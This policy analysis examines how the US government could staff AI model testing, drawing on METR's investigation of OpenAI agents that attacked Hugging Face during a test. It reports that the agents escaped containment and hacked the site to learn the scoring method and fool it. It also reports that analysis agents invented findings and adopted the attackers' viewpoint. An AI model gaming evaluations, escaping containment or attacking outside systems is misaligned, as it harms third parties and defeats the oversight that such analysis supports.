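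OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

METR found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. Early accounts had said that they did it to steal the test's answers.

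But a regulator would probably care most about the questions METR had agreed not to ask. The public's information about the safeguards comes mainly from OpenAI's own report, for which the company consulted outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike. METR also admits it knew that its report might discourage companies from giving outsiders access in the future. It says this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

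### What government bodies did

METR's account describes an investigation involving only the two nonprofits and OpenAI. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but the FBI declined to comment for Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

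Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken consumer protection law. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for internal documents. According to Axios, he complained that the company had redacted many important details from its own report. Axios called METR's investigation "incomplete and limited in scope".

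No federal rule required OpenAI to report the incident. It probably also fell below the reporting thresholds of state laws in California, Illinois and New York, according to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. They want the voluntary framework in Trump's June 2 order to cover models that companies use only internally.

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in June that would make companies disclose significant incidents. But *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that such reports are only useful if someone in government can assess them. CNAS is one of several think tanks that have proposed ways to provide experts for this work. The main plans differ over whether the experts should work for the government, a contractor or private auditors.

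### A larger CAISSI

The most detailed cost estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). It listed the jobs the administration has given CAISI, estimated the staff each would need, and compared the results with staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's AISI. A limited CAISI, able to run basic tests on new American and foreign models, would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" one, able to do everything the administration has asked, would cost $84 million.

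The four main parts of the larger budget are $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running the tests and following the field, $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million for bringing in outside expertise. The rest would pay for support staff, overhead, contractors and computing.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, 1.8 times a salary of $195,200. At that rate, the $52 million for the four main parts would pay for roughly 150 people. IFP uses the same salary for everyone but concedes that it is too low for senior researchers, whom CAISSI would have to pay through special federal schemes.

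IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That comparison is less useful than the cost estimate, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a larger government.

Congress has considered much smaller sums. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) and Roll Call (2026).

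That is less than IFP's limited version and less than the $27 million that Trump's budget requested for fiscal 2027. Obernolte thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying it was impossible to know exactly what the center would need, according to FedScoop. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The rule is probably the better explanation, because the committee's chairman and its senior Democrat also wanted more money.

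| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| $10 million | What Congress provides now |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited version |
| $27 million | The president's request for fiscal 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped version |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

The administration could act without a new law. IFP notes that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of a $1.1 billion account that pays for its laboratories. Moving $16 million from that account would bring CAISI up to the limited version but leave less money for other NIST research.

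The main objection to enlarging CAISSI is that money doesn't give it authority. In June, senior officials decided what to do about Anthropic's models with little regard for CAISSI's tests, and they could do the same with tests from a center of 200 people. A statute would make the center harder to abolish and might attract people who worry about job security. H.R. 9363 also orders a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more powers. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety.

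### Easier hiring and part-time experts

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also recommends a larger CAISI, with $50 million to $100 million a year, but focuses more on how the government hires. The institute, founded by former Trump officials, puts CAISI's full-time staff at only 20 to 30. It blames the small number on low pay, slow hiring, rules that make recruits sell company stock, and the poor reputation of government work.

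Some of its remedies need no new law. Agencies can already pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management. But the usual federal ceiling on total pay is about a fifth of what Anthropic spends on an average employee.

The institute therefore wants Congress to create a class of "Highly Qualified AI Experts", modeled on an existing Pentagon program. Each agency could hire up to 20 of them outside the usual hiring and pay rules. If the Commerce Department sent all 20 of its experts to CAISI, they would nearly double the center's staff. How many would come depends on the pay, but the institute doesn't propose a figure.

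A Senate bill proposes more modest changes to hiring. It would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

The institute proposes a reserve, attached to the US Tech Force, for people who won't give up a company job. Members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year, far more than the 120 hours expected of the executives in the Army's Detachment 201. Congress would authorize $100 million for pay and security clearances in a trial at the Pentagon.

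Someone who splits the year evenly between the Pentagon and OpenAI could do substantial technical work, but would have the same conflict of interest as the engineers whom companies lend to the Tech Force. Reservists could more safely help agencies adopt AI, secure their systems or build general testing tools. The reserve would therefore add least to the work that most lacks independent experts.

### A laboratory run by a contractor

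The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a laboratory staffed outside the civil service. It would be a federally funded research and development center, which a private organization runs for the government under a long-term contract. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way, so the federal salary cap doesn't apply to them.

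The laboratory would study how to measure AI systems, test new models for security risks, and advise on export controls. CAISSI would remain and help oversee the laboratory. The Federation expects the laboratory to attract researchers who want to work on important problems and publish the results, which companies often don't allow.

A small prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, a defense laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million. Computing costs would vary by millions of dollars depending on the laboratory's size, but the laboratory would test existing models and not need to train its own frontier model.

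Freeing a laboratory from the salary cap would not help it pay researchers more unless it also had the money to do so. The Software Engineering Institute's whole budget comes to about $186,000 per employee, which is less than the top salary CAISSI already advertises. A laboratory with the same budget could pay its researchers much more only by employing far fewer people.

The laboratory would also take time to set up. Recent laboratories have taken about 18 months from the first announcement, which the Federation acknowledges is a long time in AI. The government would still have to rely on CAISSI for the first year or two.

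### Licensed private auditors

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would leave more of the checking to the private sector. Obernolte wrote the discussion draft, dated June 2, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Transformer, it would authorize $100 million for CAISSI and move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISSI would license and oversee private organizations that audit models, and frontier developers would be required to have a licensed auditor.

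Requiring audits by law would fix one weakness of METR's investigation, which took place only because OpenAI wanted it. Private organizations can also set their own pay and hire foreigners more easily than most federal agencies can.

Developers would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, however, so a company could release a model even if an auditor found its safeguards inadequate. The auditors' independence would depend on who chose and paid them. If developers did both, as companies do with their financial auditors, a strict firm might lose customers to a lenient one. CAISSI could withdraw the lenient firm's license, but only if it could tell that the firm's tests were poor.

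The bill has stalled over a separate provision to override state AI laws, which was too broad for most Democrats and left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Transformer reported that lawmakers were trying to pass parts of it individually and might take up the section on auditors after the midterm elections.

### Does a government need experts to hire experts?

Someone in government has to choose the contractor or license the auditor, decide what to ask, and recognize a bad answer. The argument that this requires some in-house experts is often called the smart-buyer argument, and federal rules already reflect a version of it. The Federation explains that an agency can sponsor a research center only if the agency has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work.

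NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs, has landed several rovers on Mars and is one of the Federation's main examples of success. NASA sets the broad goals and leaves much of the detail to the laboratory, an approach that an expert panel recommended in a study the Federation cites. Some goals also come from outside NASA. For example, the National Academies recommended a mission to bring back Martian samples before NASA assigned the laboratory its Perseverance rover.

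This shows that delegation can work well, but NASA has many engineers of its own, and anyone can see whether a rover has landed. If a contractor reports that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon, an official can't check the claim as easily. The testers may have asked the wrong questions or failed to draw out what the model could do, and a sponsor needs more expertise to catch failures that are harder to see.

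The Energy Department has had more trouble with its contractors. After concerns about how it managed its laboratories, it increased oversight, and critics then complained of micromanagement. More experts at the department might help it judge which decisions to leave to the laboratories, but they wouldn't remove the tension between the department's control and the laboratories' freedom.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had the power to refuse approval, but an international panel of aviation regulators later found that it had known too little about a piece of the plane's flight control software to assess it independently.

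The FAA relied on company employees for decades while flying became much safer, which is a good reason not to insist that a government do all its own testing. It is a weaker argument for doing without in-house experts, because the FAA employs thousands of safety staff and still missed the problem. AI testing also lacks the settled standards that make it possible to check other people's work in aviation.

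Outsiders can supply some of the expertise a buyer needs. Covino and colleagues published a list of questions for Congress to ask about the Hugging Face incident, including how often models try to escape containment in OpenAI's tests. A senator's office could send those questions without employing an AI researcher. It would have a harder time judging whether the answers were complete, or noticing if a company had defined "escape" so narrowly that few cases counted.

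The smart-buyer argument is convincing that a government needs some in-house experts, but it doesn't show how many. A government that hires contractors might need only a few dozen, but they would have to know enough to disagree with the contractors. The government would therefore still have to recruit experts under every plan for outside testing. CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, so the government, its contractors and its auditors would all be recruiting from much the same companies.

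### Whether AI can do the testers' work

If good testers are scarce, a government might use AI to do some of their work. METR's investigation is a realistic trial of this. Three people had six days to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in that time without the agents.

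The agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and expects there are others it didn't catch.

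GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out. A government that used OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's models would have the same worry. It could repeat part of the analysis with another company's model, though different models may share some weaknesses.

METR got somewhat better results by changing the instructions it gave the analysis agents. Checking the agents' work by hand remained difficult because their reports were long, hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators study AI agents for a living, but they still had to defer substantially to the analysis agents. Officials without technical training would be in a weaker position.

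The investigation also tested AI on only part of an evaluator's job. The analysis agents searched the records of a known incident, but they didn't have to find an unknown danger in a new model or decide whether the evidence justified delaying its release. Covino and colleagues want the government to automate more of its defensive research, but their plan includes training staff as well as providing secure computing and access to frontier models.

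For now, AI can help a few experts do more, but somebody still has to check its output. A testing body that uses AI this way also has to pay for the computing. METR's six days of analysis used about $400,000 worth, more than IFP budgets for a government scientist for a year. IFP's $84 million budget includes about $5.7 million a year for computing, which about 14 investigations of that size would use up.
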